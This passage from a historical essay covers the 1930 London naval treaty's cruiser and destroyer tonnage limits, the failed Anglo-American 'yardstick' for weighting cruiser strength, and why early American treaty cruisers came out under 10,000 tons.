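| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Japan's total came to 69.8 per cent of the American one, almost exactly the 70 per cent it had sought. Its share was 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and 100 per cent in submarines. Under global tonnage, Japan could have matched the Americans in heavy cruisers with the same total by building fewer destroyers.

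The treaty also limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Commonwealth and 12 for Japan. The United States could give up any of its last three and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it gave up all three, it would have 338,998 tons of cruisers, two tons less than the British total. This fixed rate of exchange was simpler than the "yardstick", the formula negotiators had sought for weighting cruiser tons by age, size and guns.

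Article 17 allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers, up to ten per cent of the allowance of the category receiving the tonnage. Britain could therefore move up to 19,220 tons from destroyers to light cruisers, or 15,000 the other way. The Japanese limits, in the same order, were 10,045 and 10,550 tons. Unlike the French plan, the treaty did not require notice of a transfer, although the reports on each new ship would reveal one.

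France and Italy had no category limits, so Article 21 allowed each of the other three powers to exceed its own limits if it considered ships built by a country outside Part III a threat to its security. That power first had to tell the other two which category it was increasing, by how much and why. They could then increase theirs in proportion.

Article 8 exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from the tonnage limits. It also exempted those of up to 2,000 tons if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, at most four guns above 3 inches, and a designed speed of no more than 20 knots. These terms suited slow escorts and gunboats. Transports and other support ships were exempt on similar conditions, including a ban on armour. A separate list let each navy keep certain old or specialised vessels outside its totals, and Japan's came to 61,430 tons. Small submarines did count toward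 the totals, unlike in the Anglo-French plan.

### What a hidden ton was worth

Suppose the navy with 200,000 tons builds eight cruisers of 11,000 tons and reports them at 10,000. Under a global total, the false figures hide 8,000 tons, which it can use for any type of ship, such as eight more submarines that it declares accurately. Under a category limit of 80,000 tons, it could build only seven of these cruisers if it reported them honestly. The false figures let it build an eighth, but no extra submarines. Where a treaty also fixes the number of cruisers, as the London treaty did for the heavy type, the navy can't add a ship and gains only cruisers that are larger and stronger than they should be.

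Categories therefore confine the gain from a false weight to the type of ship concerned, but they give navies another reason to understate the weight of ships just above a dividing line. If a navy builds a 650-ton torpedo boat and claims it displaces 600 tons, the boat becomes exempt and none of its 650 tons count toward the destroyer total. With a single total and no exempt class, the same false figure would save only 50 tons. Twenty such boats would keep 13,000 tons out of the count, about an eighth of Japan's destroyer allowance. The navy would not have to file a false report, because the treaty did not require reports on new exempt vessels. A single total has the same weakness if it leaves out small ships.

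Any ship above 1,850 tons was a cruiser, whatever its guns. Reporting a 1,950-ton ship as 1,850 tons would therefore count it against the destroyer limit and leave more tonnage for cruisers.

None of the governments at London could check these figures. France, whose system would have made hidden tonnage easiest to use, also pressed for international supervision of disarmament, probably with the German army more in mind than foreign cruisers. Britain and the United States opposed supervision. In April 1927 Gibson, in *The Chief of the American Representation on the Preparatory Commission*, proposed relying on each government's good faith for enforcement and argued that "any attempt to control, direct or spy" would breed mistrust.

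Honest designers also had reason to build right up to the limits. No more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could go into ships above 1,500 tons, so a destroyer of 1,510 tons used up part of that allowance, while one of 1,500 tons did not. An escort of 1,900 tons with four 6-inch guns was exempt at a designed speed of 20 knots, but at 21 knots it counted as a light cruiser. Because only gun calibre separated light cruisers from heavy ones, a navy could build a 10,000-ton ship with as many 6.1-inch guns as it could carry and count it as light. Japan designed torpedo boats to displace just under 600 tons.

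The Washington definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the carrier total. Article 3 of the 1930 London treaty closed this gap by extending the definition to carriers of any displacement.

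## The Anglo-American yardstick for comparing cruisers, 1929–1930

A separate total for cruisers did not make two cruiser fleets equal, because navies could use the same tonnage to build very different ships. With 300,000 tons each, the United States could build thirty of the 10,000-ton, 8-inch-gun ships it preferred, and Britain could build fifty 6,000-ton ships with 6-inch guns. The British fleet could guard twenty more places at once, but the American ships could fire heavier shells farther.

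At Geneva in 1927 the two governments did not come close to agreeing on cruiser tonnage. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, recounts that the Americans raised their figure from 300,000 tons to 400,000, but Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, one of their delegates, expected to use 250,000 of that for heavy cruisers, the type Britain most wanted to restrict. Jones put the British demand at 600,000 tons.

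After the conference failed, Congress enlarged the American cruiser programme. By February 1929 the programme came to 33 cruisers built, building or authorised, 23 of them heavy, totalling just over 300,000 tons. Most had not yet been built. The only modern cruisers in American service were the ten 6-inch ships of the *Omaha* class, while Britain had 52 cruisers at sea.

### Gibson's offer

Hugh Gibson reopened the question in April 1929 with a speech to the League's Preparatory Commission. He suggested a "yardstick" that would count a ship's age, its unit displacement (the size of the individual ship) and the calibre of its guns. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes the wide praise the speech received in Britain and elsewhere after years of deadlock. Gibson warned that no technical formula could end naval competition without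 a political decision to end it.

The Secretary of State had asked the US Navy's General Board for a "yardstick" as early as 1921, before the Washington conference. In February 1929 Jones suggested to the State Department a formula for valuing a 6-inch cruiser against the 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns. Under this formula, the American programme and the existing British cruisers might both fit under 300,000 tons. According to Braisted, the General Board does not seem to have heard about the proposal before Gibson made it publicly.

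Gibson told Robert Craigie, a Foreign Office official, that a yardstick was "ready in the President's safe". TIME also wrote of a "Hoover Formula" in Gibson's brief case and reported that American naval experts had given a copy of the plan to the First Lord of the Admiralty. Hall, who worked from the archives of both governments, found no justification for Gibson's claim. President Hoover had been thinking about the problem but had no formula. When Gibson came to London in June, the British expected to see the yardstick, and he had to tell Craigie that the President had sent it back to the Navy Department for "repairs and modifications".

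### The weights

The Secretary of the Navy first asked the General Board for a yardstick on 31 May, more than a month after Gibson's speech. The Board answered that nobody was likely to produce a formula that reflected a ship's real combat value. If the government insisted on having one, the Board said, the formula should use only age and displacement, the two factors least open to argument. Hoover then asked Jones for figures of his own, and Jones replied with a long memorandum on the shortage of American cruisers and bases.

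On 11 July the Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, tried to settle the principles himself in a telegram to Charles Dawes, the new American ambassador in London (State Department, 1929). He named displacement, guns and age as the elements of the yardstick and left out protection, speed and living conditions as "entirely relative to the other factors". He did not expect "a mathematical nicety". He also wanted to use the yardstick as a rate of exchange, so that a navy could move a limited tonnage from one category to another.

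A second telegram, sent later in July and also in the State Department volume, made the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns the standard, and every other cruiser would count for less. Stimson proposed a life of 20 years for a cruiser, 16 for a destroyer and 13 for a submarine, and he wanted to compare the fleets as they would stand in 1936. If Britain accepted all this, he wrote, the only technical question left would be how much to deduct for age and for smaller guns.

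Stimson had also drafted factors for weighting tonnage by ship size. In Hall's example, 8,100 tons of heavy cruiser would equal 9,000 tons of light cruiser or 10,000 tons of destroyer. But Hall's statement of the rule contradicts this example. It rates each ton of heavy cruiser at 90 per cent of a ton of light cruiser, which would make 8,100 heavy tons worth only 7,290 light ones. The example is probably right, since Stimson needed to justify matching a smaller American total in large ships with a larger British total in small ones. The General Board rejected the scheme on 15 July. It objected that destroyers and cruisers did different work, and it feared that a formula with two classes of cruiser would push the navy into building the smaller one.

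For age and guns Braisted found actual numbers. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. Crews loaded the smaller gun by hand and fired it faster, so in his view it delivered the same weight of shell and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He put the value of a cruiser at the end of its twenty years at 60 per cent of its original value, and the General Board put it at 50. Braisted does not describe how they combined the two factors. The simplest way is to multiply:

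effective tons = displacement × age factor × gun factor

The table applies this to a new heavy cruiser and to an invented 6-inch cruiser of 5,000 tons at the end of its life. The last row uses an invented gun factor of 0.70, for comparison.

| Ship and weights | Displacement (tons) | Age factor | Gun factor | Effective tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New 8-inch cruiser | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
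| Old 6-inch cruiser, Jones's weights | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 2,880 |
| Old 6-inch cruiser, General Board's age factor | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 2,400 |
| Old 6-inch cruiser, invented gun factor | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2,100 |

In unweighted tons, the new ship equals two old ones. It equals about three and a half under Jones's weights and more than four under the Board's age factor. Nearly all the change comes from age, since a brand-new 6-inch cruiser of 5,000 tons would lose only 200 tons under Jones's gun factor.

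### Which weights helped which navy

A low value for 6-inch cruisers favoured Britain, because the less each British ton counted, the more tons Britain could keep before its fleet was rated above the American one. A high value for them therefore helped the United States. Jones had argued for years that the 8-inch cruiser was far superior. Once that superiority was to be measured in tons, he warned against underrating the smaller ship, especially in a navy with as many bases as Britain's.

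Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, made the opposite case for British cruisers. He told Dawes and Gibson on 6 August that the cruisers did "police" work in the colonies and were only partly fighting ships. Some people in Washington seem to have been ready to accept this. *Reduction of Sea Power*, a press dispatch of 14 August, reported that the Americans would probably assign a low value to cruisers used mainly for policing the seas.

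A steep deduction for age also favored Britain, because it reduced the score of Britain's aging cruisers but barely affected the American fleet, most of which had yet to be built. Whatever the exact weights, a yardstick would score the newer, larger and more heavily armed American fleet higher per ton and so entitle it to fewer tons, which gave the General Board a good reason to prefer plain tonnage.

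Jones and the Board did not show the British their weights, so MacDonald could only infer them from the American offers. On 23 August he complained that the latest offer treated eight extra 8-inch cruisers and ten *Omaha*s as adding only a tenth to American strength, and he asked to see the formula behind it. Hall describes no rival British formula in these months. The Americans also asked Japan to prepare a yardstick, but neither they nor the British ever consulted a Japanese yardstick, and Hall suspects the Americans asked in order to make Japan feel included.

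### From sixty cruisers to three

With no agreed formula, the talks turned into bargaining over numbers of ships. Gibson had suggested this approach to Craigie on 27 June, saying that each government could state its minimum, the two minimums could count as parity, and the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result". MacDonald still wrote to Dawes in July that "We can do little now without the yardstick". Stimson answered on 22 July that a formula could hardly close the gap between the British programme, which he put at 402,800 tons, and the American one, at about 300,000. MacDonald disputed the British figure as out of date.

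On 29 July MacDonald proposed 60 cruisers for Britain, 15 heavy and 45 light. Stimson pointed out that this was more than the 52 in service. MacDonald replied that armaments included what a country would otherwise have to build, so a smaller programme counted as a reduction. On 8 August he lowered his proposal to 50 cruisers, and within a week both governments thought they were close to agreement.

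| Date | British cruisers | American cruisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, 1927 | 70–75 ships, about 600,000 tons | 250,000–300,000 tons |
| 29 July 1929 (MacDonald's proposal for both) | 15 heavy, 45 light | 18 heavy, up to 20 light |
| 15 August 1929 | 50 ships, about 330,000 tons | 23 heavy, 10 light, about 300,000 tons |
| 11 September 1929 | 50 ships, 339,000 tons | 21 heavy, 15 light, 315,000 tons |
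| London treaty, April 1930 | 15 heavy, 339,000 tons in all | 18 heavy, 323,500 tons in all |

The British total rose by 9,000 tons at the end of August because MacDonald now wanted to replace fourteen old cruisers by 1936, while the Americans had understood him to mean seven. Stimson wrote that "we shall have to reconsider the entire situation". The increase was much larger than 9,000 tons on a yardstick that discounted older ships. If the seven extra ships to be replaced weighed 5,000 tons each and counted at half their weight, they would total 17,500 effective tons. Replacing them with seven new ships with a combined weight of 44,000 tons, counted in full, would add 26,500 effective tons to the British fleet.

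Hoover put the new British figure to the General Board, which asked for 339,000 tons as well: 21 heavy cruisers, the ten *Omaha*s and eight new 6-inch ships. On 11 September he called the admirals to the White House and demanded that they apply a yardstick to reduce the American total. They estimated that counting displacement and age might cut the eight new ships to five. When he pressed them, they conceded that counting gun calibre might remove one more.

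The President took this as agreement to four. The Board protested that it had only done the arithmetic and did not accept the formula as a test of parity. The Secretary of the Navy, the Under Secretary of State and finally Stimson followed the admirals back to their rooms, and after eight that evening they settled on five. Stimson later remembered Jones dismissing the yardstick that day as camouflage.

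By then the yardstick had reduced the American total by 24,000 tons, about 7 per cent, and the two governments disagreed over only three ships. A telegram from Stimson to Dawes that month, also in the State Department volume, explains the disagreement. The United States wanted 21 cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. MacDonald would accept 18 and suggested replacing the other three with either four 6-inch cruisers or three 10,000-ton ships with 6-inch guns. The General Board saw no advantage in putting 6-inch guns on so large a ship and preferred about 7,000 tons for that type. *Naval Parity* (Hawera Star, 1929) reported that in November Dawes called the difference a minor matter of 30,000 tons out of 2,400,000.

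A better formula could not have closed this last gap, because the gap concerned Japan. MacDonald told the Americans that he had no wish to limit their fleet for its own sake. According to an American telegram from London in the State Department papers, he disregarded any possibility of war between the two countries and so did not need to balance their fleets exactly. But Japan wanted 70 per cent of the largest navy's cruisers. If the United States had 23 heavy cruisers, Japan could claim 16, one more than Britain. If it had 21, Japan could claim nearly 15, and if it had 18, Japan could claim 12 or 13, which MacDonald thought Australia and New Zealand might accept. The yardstick compared only the American and British navies, and Braisted found no sign that Jones or the Board seriously considered what Japan would ask for.

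MacDonald visited Hoover in October, and the two got on well, but the three cruisers were still in dispute when the conference opened in London in January 1930.

### The bargain at London

Stimson, who led the American delegation, chose Admiral William Pratt as an adviser because Pratt was sympathetic to an agreement. On 27 January Pratt showed the naval staff a plan for 18 heavy cruisers. In return, the allowance for new 6-inch ships would double from 35,000 tons to 70,000. Jones wanted the General Board's figure of 21 heavy cruisers. Captain Van Keuren, a naval constructor on the American staff, criticized the 8-inch cruiser as "an artificial type" whose designers had sacrificed protection to speed and gun weight. On 4 February Stimson spoke to Jones of "the futility" of the yardstick. Jones replied that he might have invented it himself, but had meant it only for particular programmes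 at a particular time. Hoover approved the 18 cruisers the next day.

Stimson then announced the offer to the press, and TIME printed it beside MacDonald's reply. The United States would have 18 heavy cruisers to Britain's 15, an advantage of 30,000 tons, and Britain would have 42,000 tons more in 6-inch ships. To remove any doubt about fairness, each country could duplicate the other's cruiser fleet. TIME gave 339,000 tons as Britain's total if it copied the American fleet, but this must be a slip. Britain was already asking for 339,000 tons, and copying the American fleet would have reduced its total to 327,000. The United States would have gone up to 339,000 by copying the British fleet.

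Under the offer, a side that thought the other had the better fleet could adopt the same one, so nobody needed to agree on what a 6-inch gun was worth. MacDonald accepted only half of this. He was willing to let a country give up heavy cruisers for light ones but did not mention the reverse. The only part of the offer that the treaty kept was the American right to exchange three heavy cruisers for light ones. Britain also dropped three 8-inch ships planned under its 1928 and 1929 programmes, the First Lord told the Commons in April 1930 (Hansard, 1930). The Americans agreed to finish two of their 18 heavy cruisers only after 1936, partly to satisfy Japan. Until then, Japan's 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers would be about 68 per cent of the American 160,000.

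The two governments never agreed on a yardstick, and the treaty contains none. But its tonnages imply one. Let *w* be the value of a ton of light cruiser when a ton of heavy cruiser counts as 1, and ignore age. Then

British fleet = 146,800 + 192,200 × *w*

American fleet = 180,000 + 143,500 × *w*

The British and American effective cruiser totals are equal when *w* is 0.68. If Jones was right that *w* was 0.96, the British total was about 13,600 effective tons larger, whereas at 0.5 the American total was larger by 8,850.

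The exchange clause, at 15,166 light tons for each 10,000-ton heavy cruiser, gives almost the same ratio, 0.66. The 15,166 figure comes from the gap in total tonnage, not from guns or armour. With 15 heavy cruisers and 143,500 tons of light ones, the Americans would have been 45,500 tons short of the British total, and a third of that is 15,166. The negotiators had fixed the result first and then chosen a rate to match, as Gibson had suggested in June 1929.

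### Was a weighted ton a better unit?

The best argument for the yardstick is that tonnage alone leaves out things everyone agreed were important, such as age. A cruiser about to be scrapped uses up as much of a navy's allowance as a new one of the same tonnage. Pratt defended the idea at the Senate's hearings on the treaty in May 1930. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarises his view that "fleet combat strength" was a definite quantity that experts could measure with reasonable accuracy. He argued that if negotiators also tried to count trade routes, merchant ships and bases, each side would have too many claims for a friendly agreement to be possible.

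Rear Admiral Chase of the General Board told the same committee that nobody could compute fighting strength exactly. He wanted equal tonnage for both countries, with each free to build the ships it needed. He called copying another fleet "fundamentally unsound", because identical ships do not serve two countries equally well. Rear Admiral Hough said that under the treaty the Americans could match Britain's tonnage with 15 heavy cruisers, but they would then have many ships they did not think suited to their needs. Four of the witnesses held that the treaty gave the United States parity with Britain, and nine held that it did not.

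The critics were right that the weights had no firm basis. The Board had warned that the values for age and guns were subjective, and its own age factor differed from Jones's by ten points, though both were American and drew on the same experience. Outside the negotiations, people used the word "yardstick" for whatever comparison suited them. *The American Fleet*, a newspaper article of January 1930, used it to argue that Britain had no 6-inch cruiser comparable to the *Omaha*s. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called the parity of October 1929 "a fiction" but accepted it because the two countries had renounced war.

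Stimson's choice of factors was also a weakness. He left out protection, so the yardstick did not mark down the thinly armoured 10,000-ton ships that Van Keuren criticised. Adding armour and speed would have made the measure more realistic, but the negotiators would have had two more weightings to argue about, and a foreign navy can see a ship's guns much more easily than its armour.

A yardstick would not have made false reports any harder, because its formula started from displacement and each government supplied its own figures. A navy that hid 1,000 tons in a new heavy cruiser would have hidden 1,000 effective tons. On Jones's weights, the same 1,000 tons in a twenty-year-old ship with 6-inch guns would have counted as only 576, so navies would have gained most by underreporting their newest and strongest ships.

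## American and British cruisers built below the limit

While the yardstick talks counted every new heavy cruiser at 10,000 tons, the United States was building ships about 900 tons lighter. The Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U.S. Naval Vessels* (1935) lists *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City*, the first American cruisers designed to the Washington limits, at a standard displacement of 9,100 tons each. The six ships of the *Northampton* class that followed ranged from 9,050 to 9,300 tons. Together the eight cruisers were 7,100 tons under their combined limit, slightly more than the displacement of an *Omaha*-class cruiser.

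### Why the ships came out light

Designers had to estimate a ship's weight before it was built, and the treaty made coming out too heavy much worse than coming out too light. A cruiser 500 tons under the limit was weaker than it could have been, but one 500 tons over it broke the treaty, and the navy would have to remove guns or armour to make it legal. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent either way, a designer who wanted to be sure of staying under 10,000 tons had to aim for about 9,500, and the finished ship could weigh as little as about 9,050.

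*Northampton* weighed exactly that, though the 5 per cent is only an illustration. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, an American newspaper story of the early 1930s, is the best direct evidence. It attributes the ships' low weight to a safety factor that the designers set too high because they feared exceeding the limit. It also reports that the navy offered builders bonuses for saving weight, and that the builders turned to electric welding and aluminium. The bonuses reduced the weight further, although the estimate already included a large margin.

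The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 18-A*, a plan from April 1925, describes a ten-gun ship with a normal displacement of 11,410 tons, which included part of the fuel. On trial, *Pensacola* displaced 10,617 tons and *Salt Lake City* 10,826. If they carried loads similar to the one assumed in the plan, they were roughly 600 to 800 tons lighter than that design.

The navy could not easily use the weight it saved for armour once construction was under way, because the savings appeared a little at a time, all over the ship, after the yards had ordered the plates and built the frames to carry them. The next class did not benefit either, because the yards laid the keels of all six *Northampton*s between March and September 1928, before the navy could weigh any of the eight ships in the water. The first to float was *Salt Lake City*, on 23 January 1929.

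### What 900 tons would have bought

*Pensacola* had an inch of deck armour over most of its length and 2.5 inches of side armour, rising to 4 inches beside the magazines. The 900 tons left under the treaty limit could have made the belt four inches thicker, at about 220 tons per inch, or the deck two inches thicker, at about 430 tons per inch for a deck 400 feet by 60. These figures leave out the extra structure needed to support the armour.

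History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers* explains that the class's thin armour was partly a choice. The designers expected the ships to outrange cruisers with 6-inch guns and wanted protection against the 5-inch guns of destroyers. They thought a fight with another 8-inch cruiser would take place at such close range that no armour the ships could carry would help. While the ships were under construction, the navy realised that better fire control would let 8-inch guns hit at much longer ranges. Later calculations showed that 8-inch shells could pierce the belt at up to 24,000 yards and the deck over the magazines at 16,000.

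The ships became known as "tin clads". In November 1926, within weeks of *Pensacola*'s keel being laid, *Scientific American*'s *The Treaty Cruiser* questioned whether the type was worth building and called its speed and guns "Offset By Poor Protection". According to History of War, both *Pensacola*s survived the Second World War, while the Japanese sank three of the six *Northampton*s and three of the seven better-armoured *New Orleans* class. The numbers are too small, and the battles too different, to show what thicker armour would have done.

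The lower weight had mixed effects at sea. Each inch of *Pensacola*'s draught corresponds to 62 tons, so the ship floated about 15 inches higher than a 10,000-ton ship with the same hull. It also needed about 5 per cent less power at a given speed, or could go roughly half a knot faster on the same power.

The *Pensacola*s rolled heavily, and the navy altered their hulls and superstructures in the 1930s to reduce the rolling. The main cause seems to have been too much weight high in the ship, from the heavy tripod foremast and the three-gun turrets mounted above the smaller two-gun ones. Armour along the waterline would have lowered the centre of gravity, but it would also have reduced the freeboard, the height of the deck above the water, by 15 inches in ships whose bows were already low. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *10000 Ton Light Cruiser with Forecastle* describes a plan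 of September 1925 with a raised deck forward for better seakeeping. The *Northampton*s had this feature, but the *Pensacola*s never did, though 900 spare tons would easily have covered its weight.

### British ships and later American ones

Britain's equivalent was the County class of thirteen cruisers, including two for Australia, each with eight 8-inch guns. The class had three groups, named after *Kent*, *London* and *Norfolk*. The American figures in the table come from the 1935 register, and the British ones are the usually published standard displacements. The nominal design weight of all these classes was the treaty maximum.

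| Class | Ships | Designed (tons) | Completed (tons) | Permitted (tons) | Unused per ship (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pensacola* | 2 | 10,000 | 9,100 | 10,000 | 900 |
| *Northampton* | 6 | 10,000 | 9,050–9,300 | 10,000 | 700–950 |
| County, *Kent* group | 7 | 10,000 | about 9,750–9,850 | 10,000 | 150–250 |
| County, *London* group | 4 | 10,000 | about 9,850 | 10,000 | 150 |
| County, *Norfolk* group | 2 | 10,000 | about 9,950 | 10,000 | 50 |
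| *Portland* | 2 | 10,000 | 9,800–9,950 | 10,000 | 50–200 |
| *New Orleans* (first five) | 5 | 10,000 | 9,950–9,975 | 10,000 | 25–50 |

The first British cruisers came within 2.5 per cent of the limit, and each later group came closer. The first two American classes fell 7 to 9.5 per cent short, but later ships soon came closer. The US Navy signed the contracts for *Portland* and *Indianapolis* in August 1929 and laid the first keel in February 1930, two months after *Salt Lake City* entered service. They were the first American class whose builders could use actual weights from a finished treaty cruiser. Both ships carried eight 5-inch anti-aircraft guns instead of four.

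The *New Orleans* class used up the rest of the margin, mostly on armour. Its hull was more than four feet narrower than *Northampton*'s and floated three feet deeper. The register lists an estimate of exactly 10,000 tons for *Quincy* and *Vincennes*, the last two of the class, for *Wichita*, the last of the 18 heavy cruisers, and for the seven new 6-inch cruisers of the *Brooklyn* class. An estimate equal to the limit leaves no room for error, so a designer would choose one only after learning to trust the weight calculations or ceasing to worry much about a small excess.

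### Ships that nobody paid for

By the Navy Department's figures, three of which were estimates, the 18 American heavy cruisers totaled 172,425 tons, against an allowance of 180,000. The United States could not use the remaining 7,575 tons, because the 1930 treaty also limited it to 18 heavy cruisers. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected* called it "a moot question" whether the navy could move the unused tonnage to 6-inch cruisers. The treaty's transfer clause covered only light cruisers and destroyers, so its terms did not allow this.

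Before 1930, navies had no limit on their total cruiser tonnage, so building a cruiser below the individual limit sacrificed only that ship's potential strength. The London negotiators gave no credit for actual weights. Britain's allowance of 146,800 tons is exactly the total for thirteen County-class cruisers at 10,000 tons each and two smaller cruisers at 8,400 tons each.

The United States left much more tonnage unused by not building ships than by building them below the limit. Time's *Pratt's Fleet* reported in 1930 that the country still had 188,500 tons of cruisers to build under the London treaty, and that only 70,000 tons were under construction or had funding. The other 118,500 tons were about 17 times the tonnage that the first eight cruisers had left unused. Funding had been slow before the Depression too. Congress authorised those eight ships in December 1924, but the yards did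 not lay the last keel until September 1928.

In 1930 President Hoover rejected a large building programme the navy had recommended. By April 1933, according to the press dispatch *United States Navy*, the Navy Department had prepared a plan for his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, at about a third of that programme's cost. It would bring the fleet to roughly the strength allowed by the London treaty, adding 20 destroyers, five light cruisers, four submarines and an aircraft carrier over three years for 230 million dollars. Congress voted money that June as part of its recovery programme, and in March 1934 it authorised building up to the treaty totals.

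According to the register, the navy had 15 modern heavy cruisers in service on 1 July 1935, totaling 142,425 tons. It was still below its allowance, partly because the treaty set the earliest dates for the last three ships. The treaty does not explain the shortfall in light cruisers, where the ten *Omaha*s made up 70,500 tons of an allowance of 143,500 and none of the seven *Brooklyn*s was finished. The navy had plenty of old destroyers, but the first of their replacements dated only from 1932, according to the Destroyer History Foundation. Battleships totaled 464,300 tons against a limit of 525,000 because the London treaty had stopped replacements for all signatories, not because of thrift.

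### Honesty, inexperience or thrift

If each state weighs its own ships, a navy that reports honestly should be at a disadvantage against one that does not. A *Northampton* of 9,050 tons would be 2,950 tons lighter than a foreign cruiser that displaced 12,000 tons but was reported at 10,000. Of that difference, 2,000 tons come from the false report and 950 from the American navy's building below the 10,000-ton limit. The question is how much of the 950 tons the navy gave up because it reported honestly.

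The margin below the limit is evidence that the American navy meant to comply, because a government prepared to report a false weight has no need of a safety factor. A note in the 1935 register also corrects the listed weight of the battleship *New Mexico* from 30,000 tons to 30,800, a change no foreign navy was in a position to demand. But the same navy had listed *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 3,000 tons below their weight, so American officials were more careful with some ships than with others.

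The British complied with margins of 250 tons or less, and the later American classes with 200 or less, so compliance did not require a margin of 900 tons. Most of the difference seems to come from inexperience. Apart from the *Omaha*s, the United States had not designed a cruiser since well before the First World War, and it had never designed one to a fixed weight. The U.S. Naval Institute (1928) warned that unless the country built ships, the value of new engineering developments would "rest only on theory and not on actual practice". When the navy returned to destroyers after a break of about a decade, it undershot again, with *Dewey* at 1,345 tons and *Dale* at 1,395 against a 1,500-ton limit for most destroyers.

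Saving money explains the designs that were never built better than it explains why the finished cruisers were light. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 9* shows a cheaper ship with fewer guns, as does Design # 10. But the Board settled on ten guns, and the navy then paid bonuses for lightness. Price did not follow weight either. The contract for *Salt Lake City*'s hull and machinery was 8.7 million dollars, while private yards charged 10.6 to 10.8 million for *Northampton*s of about the same displacement.

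It is also unclear how much the navy lost. Its officers had accepted thin armour on tactical grounds, so even with a perfect weight estimate they might have used some of the 900 tons for speed or range instead of protection. The newspaper's claim that the first eight ships could have been as well protected as the last ten relies on hindsight about the distance at which battles would be fought, as well as about weight.

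### Battleships over 35,000 tons

The same two navies later built battleships that weighed more than the treaty figure. The Navy Department's register for 1938 lists *North Carolina* and *Washington* at 35,000 tons, "estimated as designed", but in 1942 *North Carolina* had a standard displacement of about 36,600 tons, 4.6 per cent more.

The designers tried to meet the limit, considering dozens of schemes and rejecting several as too heavy. But they left little margin, and they kept the figure down partly by leaving out some of the shells the magazines could hold, which is hard to reconcile with the definition's "all armament and ammunition". In July 1937, after the navy had ordered the ships with 14-inch guns, Roosevelt changed them to 16-inch. The 1942 figure also includes some wartime additions, so not all of the 1,600 tons come from the original design.

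When the yard laid *North Carolina*'s keel in October 1937, the 1936 treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. The limit rose to 45,000 tons the following June, so the excess over the original limit no longer mattered legally when the ship entered service in April 1941, more than 8,000 tons below the new one. The *South Dakota* class, which followed, displaced about 38,000 tons and was also legal.

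Britain laid down *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day of the gap between the two treaties. Britain had signed the 1936 treaty and designed the ships for 35,000 tons, but *King George V* displaced about 36,700 at the end of 1940. By then a higher ceiling applied and Britain was at war. By contrast, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which Britain completed in 1927 when 35,000 tons was a binding limit, displaced a little under 34,000.

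The *Kent* group is harder to excuse. The Admiralty rebuilt these cruisers with thicker side armour in the second half of the 1930s. After the rebuild, *Kent* displaced 14,197 tons fully loaded, which implies a standard displacement of about 10,600 tons. Under the 1936 treaty, 10,000 tons was still the limit separating cruisers from capital ships, and it is doubtful whether the Admiralty told even its own government that *Kent* had exceeded it.

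## Getting more fighting power from each treaty ton

The extra weight in *Kent* came from adding armour to a ship already close to its limit. A designer who wanted more armour or guns without going over the limit had two lawful options. He could move weight into things that standard displacement left out, or make the things it counted lighter.

### A shorter citadel in *Nelson*

Britain ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons in October 1921 and cancelled them the following February. The Washington Treaty let it build two 35,000-ton battleships, which became *Nelson* and *Rodney*. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the Admiralty's designers had started on smaller ships by November 1921. Their first three sketches had 15-inch guns, because they doubted that a good 16-inch ship would fit within the limit. But Japan and the United States already had 16-inch battleships,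 and in September 1922 the Admiralty accepted a plan with nine 16-inch guns and no "Board margin", the usual allowance for weight added during construction.

Armour offered the largest savings. *Nelson*'s designers put all three turrets ahead of the bridge so that the magazines lay close together and a short citadel, the armoured box around a ship's vital parts, could cover them. They left the bow and stern almost unarmoured. The belt was 384 feet long, about 13 feet deep and up to 14 inches thick, so the two sides together weighed 6.5 tons per foot of length. If the 6.25-inch deck over the magazines was 90 feet wide, it weighed another 10 tons per foot. At these rates, a citadel 50 feet longer would have added more than 800 tons.

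The belt also sloped inwards from top to bottom, at 18 degrees from the vertical. A shell falling at 20 degrees passes through 14.9 inches of a vertical 14-inch plate, but through 17.8 inches of the same plate sloped like this, about a fifth more.

The ships gave up speed in return, reaching 23 knots on 45,000 horsepower. They also had aluminium fittings and decks of fir instead of teak. If the planking was three inches thick, the fir saved perhaps 50 tons. The navy fitted teak decks a few years later because it feared blast damage from the guns.

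In 1925 the official figure for both *Nelson* and *Rodney* was 35,000 tons, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Navypedia's *NELSON battleships (2, 1927)* lists the finished *Nelson* at 33,313 tons standard and *Rodney* at 33,730, so *Nelson* had nearly 1,700 tons to spare. Critics most wanted to improve the belt, because it did not reach far enough below the water. In firing tests on two old battleships in 1931, a shell burst just under the armoured belt and did considerable damage. Three more feet of 14-inch belt on both sides would have weighed about 580 tons, a third of *Nelson*'s unused allowance. According to Weapons and Warfare, the navy proposed a deeper belt but never fitted one.

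### Water that did not count

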